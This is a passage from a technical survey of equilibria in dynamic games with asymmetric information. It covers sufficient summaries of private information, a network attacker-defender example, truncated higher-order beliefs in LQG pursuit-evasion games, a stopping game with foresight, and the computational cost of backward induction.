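Bob must therefore randomise after green, which he is willing to do only if his belief is exactly 1/3. His belief after red is also 1/3, and there he plays U with probability 0.7. Again, he must play U with different probabilities at the same belief, because if he also used 0.7 after green, Alice would press green whenever V is minus and earn 0.4 instead of 0.3.

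There is no other equilibrium, because Alice can guarantee herself 0.52 on average and only the strategy just described achieves this. Choosing a particular rule for unexpected actions doesn't help either, since every belief other than 1/3 gives Bob a definite best reply to green. Under the rule that Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos use, for example, Bob would keep his initial belief of 0.2 after seeing green. He would then play U for certain, and Alice would press green whenever V is plus.

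Small changes to the rewards or the initial probability shift Bob's probabilities only slightly, so the example doesn't depend on these exact numbers. The model also requires that every signal can be wrong, and small errors in what Alice sees have the same effect.

Bob can even have a weak signal of his own, which makes the players' signals dependent. If his signal points to minus, he plays U after both red and green. If it points to plus, he must randomise after both, with a probability of about 0.4 after red and between about 0.6 and 0.8 after green, even though his belief is 1/3 each time.

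So conditional independence stops the chain of beliefs about beliefs but doesn't guarantee a structured equilibrium, because private and public beliefs may not determine which of several best replies a player should choose.

### Results since 2025

Recent work establishes equilibria for particular games, but not for the general model. For example, *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* constructs a belief-based equilibrium when only one player is informed. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) develops an algorithm that computes beliefs and strategies together for zero-sum LQG games. In *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025), the players repeatedly switch to best replies, and if this process converges, they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

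Tang and colleagues prove that a summary guarantees an equilibrium if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that its definition doesn't depend on the players' strategies. The public belief b doesn't meet this condition, because Bob can't calculate it without knowing how often Alice flips each sign. It is still an open problem to find a summary that depends on strategies, as beliefs do, and guarantees at least one equilibrium in every finite game.

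## Games in which an equilibrium in summarised strategies must exist

In the sign game, Bob's belief depends on how often he thinks Alice flips each sign. In some other games, the public belief is the same whatever strategies the players use. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* calls this property strategy independence of beliefs. It means that if two sets of strategies, g and g′, both give the public history c a positive probability, then

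P^g(state, private information | c) = P^g′(state, private information | c).

Every finite game with this property has an equilibrium in which players use only the public belief and their private information, and backward induction finds it.

### Signals that become public after one round

Suppose a monitor in the network game publishes both players' signals one round after they receive them. The players still have private information, because each has a fresh signal when she acts. But by round 2 the user knows the attacker's first signal, so she learns nothing more about it from an attack in round 1 and no longer needs to know the attacker's strategy to interpret that attack. If the published signals were "secure" and "not secure", the odds that the network is secure are 1 to 1, however the players chose their actions.

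Actions still affect the future, since a player who sends a request gets a more accurate signal in the next round. But everyone sees the actions and knows the error rates, so the strategies don't matter here either.

The table shows the solution to the second of two rounds for r₁ = r₂ = 1 and a cost of 0.05. It assumes both players were active in round 1, so their new signals are wrong with probability 0.1.

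| Published signals | Public probability of "secure" | User's probability of a request after a new signal "secure" / "not secure" | Attacker's probability of an attack after a new signal "secure" / "not secure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "secure" | 0.988 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 1 / 0.07 | 0 / 0.06 |
| Both "not secure" | 0.012 | 0.51 / 0 | 0 / 0.06 |

In round 1, each player adds the expected reward from round 2 to her current reward. That expected reward depends on the signals and actions, but not on the prescriptions that produced the actions, so round 1 is an ordinary finite game with fixed payoffs. Nash's theorem therefore guarantees that it has an equilibrium. The same argument applies to any earlier round.

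Behaviour changes sharply from row to row of the table. These jumps are harmless here, unlike in the original game, because changing the prescriptions can't move the public belief across a jump.

If the monitor waits two rounds, the argument fails. The attacker's first signal is still private in round 2, so an attack in round 1 is again evidence about it, and the strength of that evidence depends on the attacker's strategy. According to the paper, beliefs generally depend on strategies once the delay exceeds one round. There is an exception when one player's actions don't affect the state and the other player can't see them. Her observations can then stay private for any number of rounds, because nobody can infer anything from what she does.

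### Summaries that work if everyone uses them

Tang and colleagues generalise this result to other kinds of summary. Let h be everything a player knows in some round, and let k be her summary of it. She must be able to calculate each new summary from the last one and her new information, using a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's strategy. The players' summaries are *mutually sufficient* if, whenever the others base their actions only on their own summaries, every action u satisfies

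P(k′ | h, u) = P(k′ | k, u) and E[R | h, u] = E[R | k, u].

Here k′ is her next summary and R is her reward in this round. Once she knows k, the details she has discarded do not help her predict either. An easy way to show this is to check that k predicts the state and the others' summaries as well as h does.

Tang and colleagues prove that every finite game with mutually sufficient summaries has both a Nash equilibrium and a sequential equilibrium in which players use only the summaries. When beliefs don't depend on strategies, the public belief and the current private information together form such summaries, so the earlier result is a special case.

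The proof follows the steps of Vasal's attempt but succeeds because the possible values of the summary are known in advance. A strategy assigns a lottery over actions to each value, and the set of these strategies is compact and convex.

The network game would have mutually sufficient summaries if the players couldn't see each other's actions. The user would then learn about the network only from her own probes, so she could calculate her private belief without knowing the attacker's strategy. Given the state, the attacker's private belief would be independent of everything the user had seen. She could therefore predict both the state and the attacker's belief as well from her private belief as from her full record. So this version of the game always has an equilibrium in which each player uses only their own private belief and the round number. In the original game, the players also learn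 from each other's actions, which makes their private beliefs depend on strategies.

Mutually sufficient summaries can still exclude good equilibria. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the first player can take 1 from the second. The second player then either gives her a bonus of 1 or fines her 1, at no cost to himself. If his summary is empty, he must treat her the same way whether or not she took anything, so she takes the 1 and he ends up with −1. If he remembers what she did, there is also an equilibrium in which he rewards her for taking nothing and fines her otherwise, so she takes nothing and he ends up with 0.

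One player loses nothing by forgetting the other's action, because it doesn't affect his remaining rewards, but his forgetting affects her behaviour. Similarly, in Markov perfect equilibrium, when everyone sees the state and the actions, the current state is a mutually sufficient summary. An equilibrium in strategies that depend only on that state must therefore exist, but such strategies rule out threats based on earlier actions.

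### Summaries that lose no equilibrium payoff

Tang and colleagues also define a stronger property, which has to hold whether or not the other players compress their information. Write hᵢ for player i's information, h₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and kᵢ for player i's summary. The summary is *unilaterally sufficient* if, for all strategies,

P(state, hᵢ, h₋ᵢ | kᵢ) = F(hᵢ | kᵢ) × Φ(state, h₋ᵢ | kᵢ),

where F may depend on player i's own strategy but not on the others' strategies, and Φ may depend on the others' strategies but not on hers.

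Because of the product form, a player who knows her summary learns nothing more about the state or what the others know from the details it leaves out. Because of the restriction on F, she also learns nothing from those details about the strategies the others are using. An empty summary violates this restriction in the example with the bonus and the fine, because it leaves out whether the first player took the 1, and the probability of that depends on the first player's strategy.

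Tang and colleagues prove that if every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, players can achieve exactly the same Nash and sequential equilibrium payoffs with summaries as with full histories. Such summaries are also mutually sufficient, so an equilibrium in summarised strategies exists.

To prove this, they take any strategy g for player i and average it over the histories that share a summary:

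ρ(u | k) = Σ g(u | h) F(h | k).

If player i's action depends on details that are irrelevant to everyone else, those details work like a private lottery. The new strategy ρ replaces them with an actual lottery with the same probabilities. The other players earn the same as before, whatever strategies they use, so nobody gains a reason to deviate. The players' strategies can therefore be replaced one at a time until everyone uses a summarised strategy.

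Vasal and colleagues constructed structured strategies to reproduce payoffs, but these might not form an equilibrium, because each was built from everybody's original strategies. Here ρ uses only player i's own strategy. Tang and colleagues apply the theorem to games in which each player's private information changes independently of the others', given the actions. They show that the public history and the player's current private information together form a unilaterally sufficient summary. For example, if costs changed over time in the public-good game, the players could forget their old costs without losing any equilibrium payoff, but they would have to keep the full public history.

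The 2021 paper by Tang and colleagues makes the same distinction for competing teams whose members share information with a delay. An equilibrium in which players compress only their private information always exists, but there may be none in which they also compress the public history into beliefs.

### A payoff that depends on an irrelevant coin

The theorem doesn't extend to weak PBE, which allows any beliefs after events that the strategies rule out. In an example by Tang and colleagues, two players, here called Erin and Frank, each privately toss a fair coin marked −1 and 1. Frank can then harm Erin, which raises his payoff by 0.2 and lowers hers by 1. Erin sees whether he does, and then both simultaneously choose −1, 0 or 1. Erin gains 1 if she chooses 0 or the number on Frank's coin. Frank loses 1 if they choose the same number.

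Erin's coin has no effect on anyone's payoff and gives her no information about Frank's coin. Whether Frank harmed her is therefore a unilaterally sufficient summary for her. But there is a weak PBE in which she uses her coin to deter him.

In this equilibrium, Frank does no harm, Erin chooses 0, and Frank chooses −1. If he does harm her, she becomes certain that his coin shows the same number as hers. Choosing her own number then seems as good to her as choosing 0, so she is willing to choose it with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Frank doesn't know her coin, so he expects her to choose each of the three numbers with probability 1/3. Whatever he chooses, he expects to lose 1/3, which is more than the 0.2 he would gain by harming her.

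If Erin can't use her coin, she has only one belief about Frank's coin after he harms her. Choosing 0 always earns her 1, and another number earns as much only if she is certain it is on his coin. At least one number is therefore never worth choosing. Frank can choose that number and lose nothing, so he always harms her. Her total payoff is then at most 0, compared with 1 in the other equilibrium.

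Sequential equilibrium doesn't allow Erin's belief about Frank's coin to depend on her own coin, so the summary loses nothing under that concept. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions also rule out such a belief. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2017 version of Watson's definition allows it, because plain consistency checks each step from one information set to the next separately and doesn't compare Erin's beliefs after heads with her beliefs after tails. The lost payoff is hardly a reason for Erin to remember her coin, since the loss depends on her learning about Frank from something unrelated to him.

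### What players of the network game can forget

Tang and colleagues don't discuss the network game, but one can check directly whether it has unilaterally sufficient summaries. Let a be all the past actions, x the user's signals and y the attacker's. L_U(x | v, a) is the likelihood of the user's signals, which is the product of their probabilities in state v given her past actions. G_U(x, a) is the probability that her strategy chooses her actions in a when she sees the signals x. L_A and G_A are the same quantities for the attacker. For any strategies,

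P(v, x, y, a) = P(v) × G_U(x, a) L_U(x | v, a) × G_A(y, a) L_A(y | v, a).

The user's proposed summary k consists of the public history a and two numbers, ℓ(secure) and ℓ(not secure), which are the likelihoods of her signals in the two states. She can update k without knowing anyone's strategy, by adding the latest actions to a and multiplying each ℓ(v) by the probability of her new signal in state v.

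All sequences x with the same summary have the same likelihoods, so we can write ℓ(v) in place of L_U(x | v, a). Dividing by the total probability of k then gives

P(v, x, y | k) = [G_U(x, a) / Σ G_U(x′, a)] × [P(v) ℓ(v) G_A(y, a) L_A(y | v, a) / Σ P(w) ℓ(w) G_A(y′, a) L_A(y′ | w, a)].

The first sum runs over all signal sequences x′ with the same summary, and the second over both states w and all the attacker's possible sequences y′.

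The two brackets have the properties that the definition requires:

- The first bracket, F, contains the user's strategy but not the attacker's. It also contains neither the state nor the attacker's signals.
- The second bracket, Φ, contains the attacker's strategy but not the user's. Her signals affect it only through ℓ, which is part of her summary.

The summary is therefore unilaterally sufficient, and by symmetry so is the attacker's. With more players, each additional player adds a factor like the attacker's to the second bracket.

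For example, suppose the user always sends a request in round 1 after "secure" and sends one with probability 2/27 after "not secure". Suppose also that she sent one and that her two signals disagree. Each signal is wrong with probability 0.1, so each order of the signals has probability 0.09 in either state. The probability that "secure" came first, given that she sent a request, is therefore 1/(1 + 2/27) = 0.93. If her original strategy is to send another request only if "secure" came first, she can instead forget the order and send one with probability 0.93. The attacker then faces the same probabilities as before in either state of the network.

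Replacing signals with their likelihoods therefore loses no Nash or sequential equilibrium payoff. This depends on the signals being independent given the state. With a shared gateway reading, the second bracket would depend on more than ℓ.

The user's private belief differs from the likelihoods because it also takes into account what she has learned from the attacker's actions. But anyone who knows the public history and the strategies can calculate either from the other, because public and private evidence enter the odds as separate factors.

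Most of the growth in the user's information sets remains after this compression, because the number of public histories does not change. In round 10, the compression reduces the 1,024 signal sequences after each of the 262,144 public histories to 33.5 cases on average, so the user's information sets fall from 268,435,456 to 8,781,824.

A structured PBE also compresses the public histories, which can prevent an equilibrium from existing. In the game with three buttons, Bob has no signals to compress, so compressing the public histories is enough by itself to rule out every structured PBE.

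### Sufficient-information equilibria

Tavafoghi and colleagues also compress the public history, but they start by reducing each player's private information. What remains must pass four tests:

- The player can update it from its previous value and her new information.
- Together with the public history and the actions, all the players' compressed information predicts the next compressed information and public observations as well as their full private information would.
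- Together with the public history, it predicts the player's own reward as well as her full private information would.
- Together with the public history, it predicts the other players' compressed information equally well.

The third and fourth tests assume that the others act only on compressed information. In the network game, the likelihoods ℓ pass all four.

The public belief is then a joint distribution over the state and every player's compressed information. In a sufficient-information PBE, a player's action depends only on this public belief and her own compressed information. From these, a user of the network can calculate her private belief, her beliefs about the attacker, and the public belief that Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos use.

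Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that, as in the public-good and network games, if all other players use summarised strategies, a player has a best reply that is also a summarised strategy, and any solution found by backward induction is an equilibrium.

Their method also covers hidden actions and private observations of a changing state. Every observation must be possible after any sequence of actions, so that no player can privately find proof that someone has deviated. A player who found such proof would know that the common beliefs were wrong while the others kept relying on them. This requirement can be relaxed if everyone sees the actions.

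Equilibria in summarised strategies don't always exist, because the public belief may depend on the players' strategies. Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that at least one exists if the rule for updating the public belief doesn't depend on those strategies. Their examples include games in which players share information one round late, and games in which actions are hidden and don't affect the state.

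One of their examples is wrong as stated. In it, one player knows the state, the other doesn't, and only the uninformed player's actions affect how the state changes. They conclude that the public belief changes in the same way whatever strategies the players use. But the uninformed player sees the informed player's actions, which can reveal the state. The three-button game fits this description, because Alice knows V, nothing she does can change it, and Bob sees which button she presses, but it has no structured equilibrium. The claim would hold if the informed player's actions were hidden.

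### Private information that matters only to others

Tavafoghi and colleagues also consider games in which each player's private information affects other players' rewards but not her own. If the players' private information is independent, each player can ignore her own when choosing actions. When everyone does so, actions reveal nothing about that information, and the public belief no longer depends on strategies. An equilibrium in summarised strategies therefore always exists in these games.

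The equilibrium that must exist may be a poor one. Suppose two players each see their own fair coin, and each later earns 1 for correctly guessing the other's coin. Before guessing, each can press one of two buttons at no cost, and both see which buttons were pressed. If they ignore their own coins when pressing, the buttons reveal nothing and each expects to earn 0.5. If each presses the button that matches her coin, both can guess correctly and earn 1. This is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by misleading the other, but players can't follow it if their strategies rely on a summary that leaves out their own coins.

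### Players who don't mind what they reveal

Signalling need not prevent an equilibrium in summarised strategies from existing if players don't care what others learn from their actions. In the 1992 model of buyers, for example, a buyer's reward doesn't depend on what later buyers do.

We can solve such a game *forwards*. The first person's best choice depends only on her signal. Once we know her strategy, we can calculate the second person's beliefs and best choice, and so on. Each strategy depends only on earlier ones, so there is no circular dependence. If people break ties by a rule based on current beliefs, as with the coin toss, the result is a structured equilibrium.

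A structured equilibrium also exists when players act repeatedly and affect one another's rewards, provided that they care only about the current round. Every round of the network game then has a solution for each public belief, as the last round always does. We choose one solution for each public belief, start with the initial belief, and work forwards. Under this condition, the sign game has a structured equilibrium in which Alice always keeps the sign to collect 0.1 and Bob plays D.

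Patient buyers who can wait are not indifferent in this way, because their own choices affect what the others go on to reveal.

### Choices that reinforce each other

A different condition applies when each player is more willing to act if the others act. Suppose two players can invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each has a private signal that is wrong with probability 0.1. Investing earns 1 if the project is good and −1 if it is bad, plus 1 if the other player also invests.

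Start from strategies under which nobody ever invests. A player with a good signal then expects to earn 0.8 by investing, and one with a bad signal expects to lose 0.8. The best reply is to invest only after a good signal. If the other player does this, a player with a good signal expects 0.8 + 0.82 = 1.62, and one with a bad signal expects −0.8 + 0.18 = −0.62. Neither wants to change, so the search ends at an equilibrium. In general, each step of such a search can only make players more willing to invest, so with finitely many strategies it has to stop. (Starting from strategies under which both always invest leads to another equilibrium, in which they do.)

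No player has to randomise in these equilibria, and in both, better news never makes a player less willing to invest. In the network game, the user avoids the attacker while the attacker seeks out the user, so the same search can cycle.

Over several rounds, choices that reinforce each other do not by themselves guarantee a structured equilibrium. Actions also change later beliefs, which can reverse the link between good news and action. Carol and Dave's efforts reinforce each other in every round, but their game has an equilibrium in which a partner with good news works slightly less. Even if better news always makes a player more willing to act, the evidence she needs before acting may depend on the whole public history, so one would still have to show that it depends only on the public belief.

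## A hidden state that changes: approximate equilibria

In the network game, the network is either secure or insecure throughout the game. Real networks change when somebody finds or repairs a flaw. Suppose the network is secure in round 1 with probability 0.5 and switches to the other state before round 2 with probability 0.25. First signals are wrong with probability 0.1 and second signals with probability 0.3. Errors are independent, and the actions in round 1 reveal nothing. Payoffs in round 2 depend only on the state in round 2.

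### Old signals about an old state

After a first signal of "secure", a user believes with probability 0.9 that the network was secure in round 1. The probability that it is secure in round 2 is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. If her second signal is "not secure", it cancels the first, and her belief is 0.5. A user who gets the same two signals in the opposite order also ends up at 0.5.

These two users agree about the current state but not about the attacker. The last two columns of the table come from adding up the probabilities of all four paths the network could have taken. The second column comes from the earlier formula for a fixed state.

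| Attacker's belief that the network is now secure | Fixed-state formula | User saw "secure" first | User saw "not secure" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.155 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The formula is wrong for both users. The user who saw "secure" first assigns probability 0.86 to the network having been secure in round 1, while the other assigns 0.14. The attacker's first signal was also about round 1, so the users have different beliefs about what the attacker saw. If the attacker strikes only when the attacker's own belief is below 0.2, the second user faces more than three times the first user's risk, although both users have the same private belief and the same public history.

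Conditional independence fails because the current state does not determine the earlier ones. If the network is secure in round 2, both round-1 signals were "secure" with probability 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.61, whereas independence would give 0.7² = 0.49. The signals are independent given the whole path of states, because each then depends only on a known state and its own error. The earlier results therefore hold if the path replaces V. But a state with two values has 2^t possible paths by round t, or 1,024 by round 10, and each player needs a probability for every path.

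The growth causes no difficulty if actions keep revealing the old signals, as the partners' efforts did in the project with Gaussian signals. Then only the latest signals are private, and they are independent given the current state. The difficulty is greatest when players can't see one another's actions at all.

### Forecasting the forecasts of others

Economists know this problem from Robert Townsend's 1983 paper *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others*. In it, firms in different markets decide how much to invest while demand drifts over time. Part of that demand is common to all markets. A firm's future price depends on how much the others invest, which depends on their forecasts, so each firm wants to forecast those forecasts, and so on.

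Townsend kept the problem finite by assuming that past shocks become public after a fixed delay. The same assumption would work for the network. If everyone learned the true state three rounds later, only the last three states would be uncertain, and there would be at most eight paths to consider. Joseph Pearlman and Thomas Sargent later showed that in one of Townsend's models the regress does not arise, because all firms end up with the same forecast.

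Kristoffer Nimark instead cut off the hierarchy of beliefs at a finite order. This works when each further order matters less than the one before. In the one-round version of Carol and Dave's project, for example, a partner who ignores the other chooses an effort of 0.5 times her estimate. If she expects the other to do that, she chooses 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625 times her estimate. The next two steps give 0.5703 and 0.5713, and the limit is the equilibrium slope of 4/7. Each order of belief adds an eighth as much as the previous one. If the partners responded more strongly to each other, or if their estimates were more closely linked, the terms would shrink more slowly and the approximation would need more orders.

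### A chase with noisy sensors

*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* uses truncation of this kind in a zero-sum game. In its main example, a pursuer chases an evader across a plane. The state x consists of the differences between their positions and velocities, four numbers in all. It changes according to

x′ = Ax + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂ + w,

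where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' accelerations and w is Gaussian noise. Each player i gets a noisy measurement yᵢ = Cᵢx + vᵢ. A player knows its own measurements and its own past actions, but never sees the other's. Both know all the matrices and noise levels.

The pursuer wants to minimise, and the evader to maximise, the expected total of

xᵀQx + u₁ᵀRu₁ + u₂ᵀSu₂.

The first term grows with the distance and relative speed. R is positive and S is negative, so each player is penalized for its own acceleration. S must be large enough in magnitude, or the evader could increase the total without limit.

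Unlike the attacker's moves in the network game, an evader's acceleration leaves no public record. The players share only the rules, so they have no new common information with which to update a public belief each round. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, note that methods based on common information are not well defined when players have private noisy measurements, as they do here, and that adapting these methods is an open problem.

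*Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* traces the regress that appears as soon as the players respond to each other. If the evader does nothing, the pursuer faces a standard one-person problem and needs only a Kalman filter for the n components of the state. The evader's best reply depends on both the state and the pursuer's estimate of it, because that estimate determines where the pursuer goes next. The evader's filter therefore tracks 2n numbers. The pursuer's next reply has to track the state and those 2n numbers, for a total of 3n. At the k-th reply, the pursuer tracks (2k − 1)n numbers and the evader 2kn. In the chase, where n is 4, the pursuer's tenth reply needs 76 numbers and the evader's needs 80.

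An exact equilibrium therefore seems to require infinitely many numbers. But in the experiments, the expected cost stopped changing after a few replies. Guan and colleagues found the same in a chase between two spacecraft in which each player can also jam the other's sensor. Jamming adds a term D₂u₂ to the pursuer's measurement, and a similar term to the evader's. If the pursuer could see u₂, it would subtract the term, but it can't, so it has to estimate the jamming along with everything else.

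### What the error bound covers

*Best Response Convergence* supports the observation with a theorem about the controllability Gramian. This matrix, W, measures how strongly a player's actions can move each combination of the state and the other player's beliefs. Small eigenvalues belong to combinations that the player can hardly influence. The theorem builds an approximation Ŵ from the first l terms of a series and bounds the error:

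‖W − Ŵ‖ ≤ ε δ₁ (mN)(N − l)(κb)².

N is the number of components in the system the player faces, and m is the number of its controls. The numbers δ₁, δ₂ and so on are estimates, calculated from the system's eigenvalues, of how fast the terms shrink. ε is any number larger than δₗ/δ₁. The factor κ is large when the system's eigenvectors are nearly dependent, and b measures the size of the control matrix.

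The bound requires each player's enlarged system to be stable, meaning that disturbances die out if the player does nothing. The system must also be diagonalizable, controllable and observable. Even then, the bound is useful only if the terms shrink fast enough to outweigh κ and N, which grows with every reply.

The theorem bounds the error in a Gramian, but not the payoff lost by ignoring higher-order beliefs. The paper's conclusion that simple strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium rests on experiments. In 1,000 random games with a one-number state, the costs converged quickly every time, and about three quarters of the Gramian eigenvalues were below 10⁻⁵. Those systems were all stable by construction. The chase in the plane isn't stable, because if nobody accelerates, a difference in velocity persists and the distance keeps growing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply even to the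 pursuer's first reply in the chase, and the evidence for truncation there is entirely numerical.

### The forward and backward passes

The forward-backward method limits each player to an estimate zᵢ with as many components as the state, and to actions uᵢ = Kᵢzᵢ. It also assumes that players reason only one step about each other, and that each expects the other's estimate to equal its own:

E[z₂ | z₁] = z₁ and E[z₁ | z₂] = z₂.

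The paper calls such beliefs self-projecting and acknowledges that this is its most restrictive assumption. In the one-round project, this assumption would raise each partner's slope from 4/7 to 2/3.

The assumption lets a player predict the other's action, but the prediction is wrong whenever their estimates differ. Suppose the state is a single number, 1.5, which stays the same apart from the evader's action, and the evader adds half its own estimate. The pursuer's estimate is 2 and the evader's is 1. The pursuer expects the state to move to 2 + 1 = 3, but it moves to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the pursuer's error doubles from 0.5 to 1. In general, apart from new noise, the pursuer's error e₁ = x − z₁ changes between measurements according to

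e₁′ = (A + B₂K₂)e₁ − B₂K₂e₂.

The evader's strategy K₂ and error e₂ both appear here. When one person acts alone, she can design her filter without knowing how she will use the estimates, but in this game the filters and strategies depend on each other.

The algorithm deals with this circle by alternating between two calculations.

- The forward pass takes the strategies K as given. It starts in the first round, calculates how large the players' errors will be and how they are related, and chooses the filters.
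- The backward pass takes the filters as given. It starts in the last round, where the future cost is a quadratic function of x, e₁ and e₂, and works out new strategies for each round.

The passes repeat until neither the filters nor the strategies change. A second version, for games without a last round, alternates single steps of the two calculations. There is no proof that either version converges, though both did in the examples.

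The published forward pass appears to mishandle the correlation between the players' errors, which also caused the problem in the two-round example. The shock w enters both players' errors and so correlates them, but the formula treats it as two independent shocks. The formula also treats the players' initial errors as independent, although both players start with the same estimate and therefore the same error. This can distort the filters, but the formula for the cost of given filters handles the shared shock correctly.

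### How good the approximation is

The paper calls the result an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Under the assumption about beliefs, neither player gains by switching to another linear strategy based on an estimate of the same size. This doesn't rule out gains from separately estimating the other player's estimate or from using a nonlinear strategy. So the equilibrium is exact within a restricted model, but this condition doesn't establish how close it is to an equilibrium of the full game.

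The tests address this by comparing its cost with that of the best-reply method, which allows beliefs of unlimited order. The second column of the table gives what the paper calls the LQG cost, presumably the cost when the evader does nothing. The penalty on the evader's acceleration differs from row to row, so costs can be compared only within a row.

| Quality of the measurements | Evader passive | Unlimited orders of belief | Truncated beliefs |
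|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.002625 | 0.002895 | 0.002872 |
| Pursuer's almost exact, evader's almost useless | 0.001092 | 0.001092 | 0.001193 |
| Pursuer's almost useless, evader's almost exact | 3.8583 | 4.0241 | 3.8623 |

The gaps between the last two columns are 0.8%, 9% and 4% (the paper gives 8% for the second). Truncation works best when the players observe the state equally well, as expected, since each assumes that the other shares its estimate.

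The last row makes truncation look more accurate than it is. The gap between the two methods is a small share of the total cost because most of that cost arises whatever the evader does. A well-informed evader raises the cost above the passive case by 0.166 with unlimited beliefs but by only 0.004 with truncated beliefs, so truncation removes about 98% of the evader's effect. In the first row, the evader keeps about 91% of its effect. The paper also reports that when measurements are unequal, the strategies themselves can differ substantially between the two methods.

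Other runs with the truncated method vary the pursuer's abilities. Weakening its acceleration by 30% in one direction raises the cost from 0.0029 to 0.0038. Increasing the variance of its measurement noise in that direction from 1 to 50 raises the cost to 0.0076. If the pursuer has the noisier sensor but 50% stronger acceleration, the cost is still 0.0055, so in this example the stronger acceleration doesn't make up for the noisier sensor.

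Two pairs of strategies can have similar costs without being equally safe from exploitation. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A player who always shows heads breaks even on average against an opponent who plays heads or tails with equal probability, just as in equilibrium, but an opponent who notices can win every time.

A better test uses the upper and lower values of a zero-sum game. The upper value is the lowest maximum cost the pursuer can guarantee however the evader plays, and the lower value is the highest minimum cost the evader can guarantee however the pursuer plays. The lower value never exceeds the upper one, and they are equal when an equilibrium exists. For finite games with asymmetric information, Dhruva Kartik and Ashutosh Nayyar have calculated both by dynamic programming.

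In the sign game, Alice's floor is 0.717, but Bob's ceiling is 0.75 if he is limited to one probability. In the chase, one could find a ceiling for the truncated pursuer by solving a single one-person problem with 2n = 8 components for the evader, and a floor in the same way. The gap between the ceiling and the floor would bound how much either player could gain by deviating, which the comparison of costs does not do.

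### When one player knows everything the other knows

The chain of beliefs is much shorter if one player's information includes all of the other's. The better-informed player can then calculate the other's belief instead of estimating it. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* solves such a game exactly, even though the state changes at every moment.

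Both players watch a number X that moves at random between 0 and 1, with no tendency to rise or fall. The game ends when X reaches 0 or 1, or earlier if a player stops it. The minimiser then pays the maximiser. Suppose the payment is X if the minimiser stops the game or X reaches 0 or 1, and 0.75X if the maximiser stops first. Each player therefore prefers that the other stop. The minimiser also knows from the start whether X would reach 0 or 1 if nobody stopped the game.

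Without this foresight, the game would be trivial. The maximiser could wait and get the starting value of X on average, whatever the minimiser did. If X started at 0.5, the expected payment would be 0.5.

A minimiser with foresight knows whether X will end at 0 or 1. If it will end at 0, she never stops. If it will end at 1, she would eventually have to pay 1, so she has a reason to stop earlier. But if she always stopped at once in that case, the maximiser would infer from continued play that X was heading for 0, and he would stop too. She could then do better by waiting and paying only 0.75X. In equilibrium she therefore randomises, and stops only at the start or when X reaches a new maximum.

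The maximiser learns from the path of X and from the fact that the game is still going on. Let M be the highest value of X so far, and Γ(M) the probability that a minimiser who expects X to end at 1 has not yet stopped. By Bayes' rule, the maximiser's belief that X will end at 1 is

p = XΓ(M) / (1 − X + XΓ(M)).

Without Γ, this would be X, the probability that a random path from X reaches 1 before 0. For the payments above, the paper's equations give Γ(M) = 1 − 0.75M, and the maximiser stops when X falls to two thirds of M.

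Starting from 0.5, a minimiser who expects X to end at 1 stops immediately with probability 0.375. If the game continues, the maximiser's belief that X will end at 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.385, and he will stop if X falls to 1/3. If X first rises to 0.6 and then returns to 0.5, his belief is 0.355, because a minimiser who expected 1 had more chances to stop. The minimiser's foresight reduces the expected payment by 0.094, to 0.406. The maximiser could guarantee 0.375 by stopping at the start.

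The players need only two numbers, X and p, however long the game lasts. The minimiser knows p because she has seen everything that the maximiser has. The maximiser knows that she is certain of the outcome, so he only has to estimate which outcome she knows. Beliefs after surprising moves also cause no difficulty, because stopping ends the game, so nobody has to interpret an unexpected stop, and continued play always has positive probability before X reaches an end.

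In earlier papers on stopping games, the informed player had other advantages, such as knowing the payoffs or the direction in which X tends to drift. The state in those games also has to include the uninformed player's belief.

A player who sees the hidden state exactly still doesn't necessarily know everything the other player knows. A pursuer with a perfect sensor knows where the evader is, but not what the evader's faulty sensor has shown, so the pursuer still has to estimate the evader's estimate. Some early work on LQG games separated estimation from control, as in a one-person problem, to solve cases in which one player sees the state perfectly. According to Guan and colleagues, that approach doesn't carry over directly when both players have their own noisy measurements.

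## The cost of computing an equilibrium

Even when a structured equilibrium exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. According to *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, methods like that of Vasal and colleagues reduce the complexity of the search "from double-exponential to linear in time".

The double exponential comes from using full histories. The number of information sets grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Backward induction over public beliefs takes one step per round, so the claim of linear time holds only if the steps don't get longer as rounds are added. The claim also doesn't specify how long each step takes.

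### One step in the public-good game

In the public-good game, each step has to cover every pair of probabilities (πA, πB). There are infinitely many pairs, so a computer has to use a grid. With a spacing of 0.1, the grid has 11 × 11 = 121 points.

At each point, the program looks for four probabilities of contributing, one for each player and cost. Vasal and colleagues divide the possible solutions into 3⁴ = 81 cases, according to whether each probability is 0, 1 or in between. In 16 cases all four are 0 or 1, and the program only checks that no player would gain by switching. It solves for one unknown in 32 cases and for all four in one case. The number of cases is the same in every round, so for this game the computing time is linear in the number of rounds.

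The grid introduces errors because an updated belief usually falls between two grid points. Suppose πA is 0.1 and πB is 0.18 before the last round. A low-cost Bob then has an expected payoff of 0.8. If the program rounds πB to 0.2 and uses the solution in which only Ann contributes, it computes his payoff as 0.9. A finer grid makes such errors rarer but not smaller, because Bob's payoff jumps at 0.2. Vasal and colleagues used a grid for their infinite-horizon results, so those results are numerical approximations.

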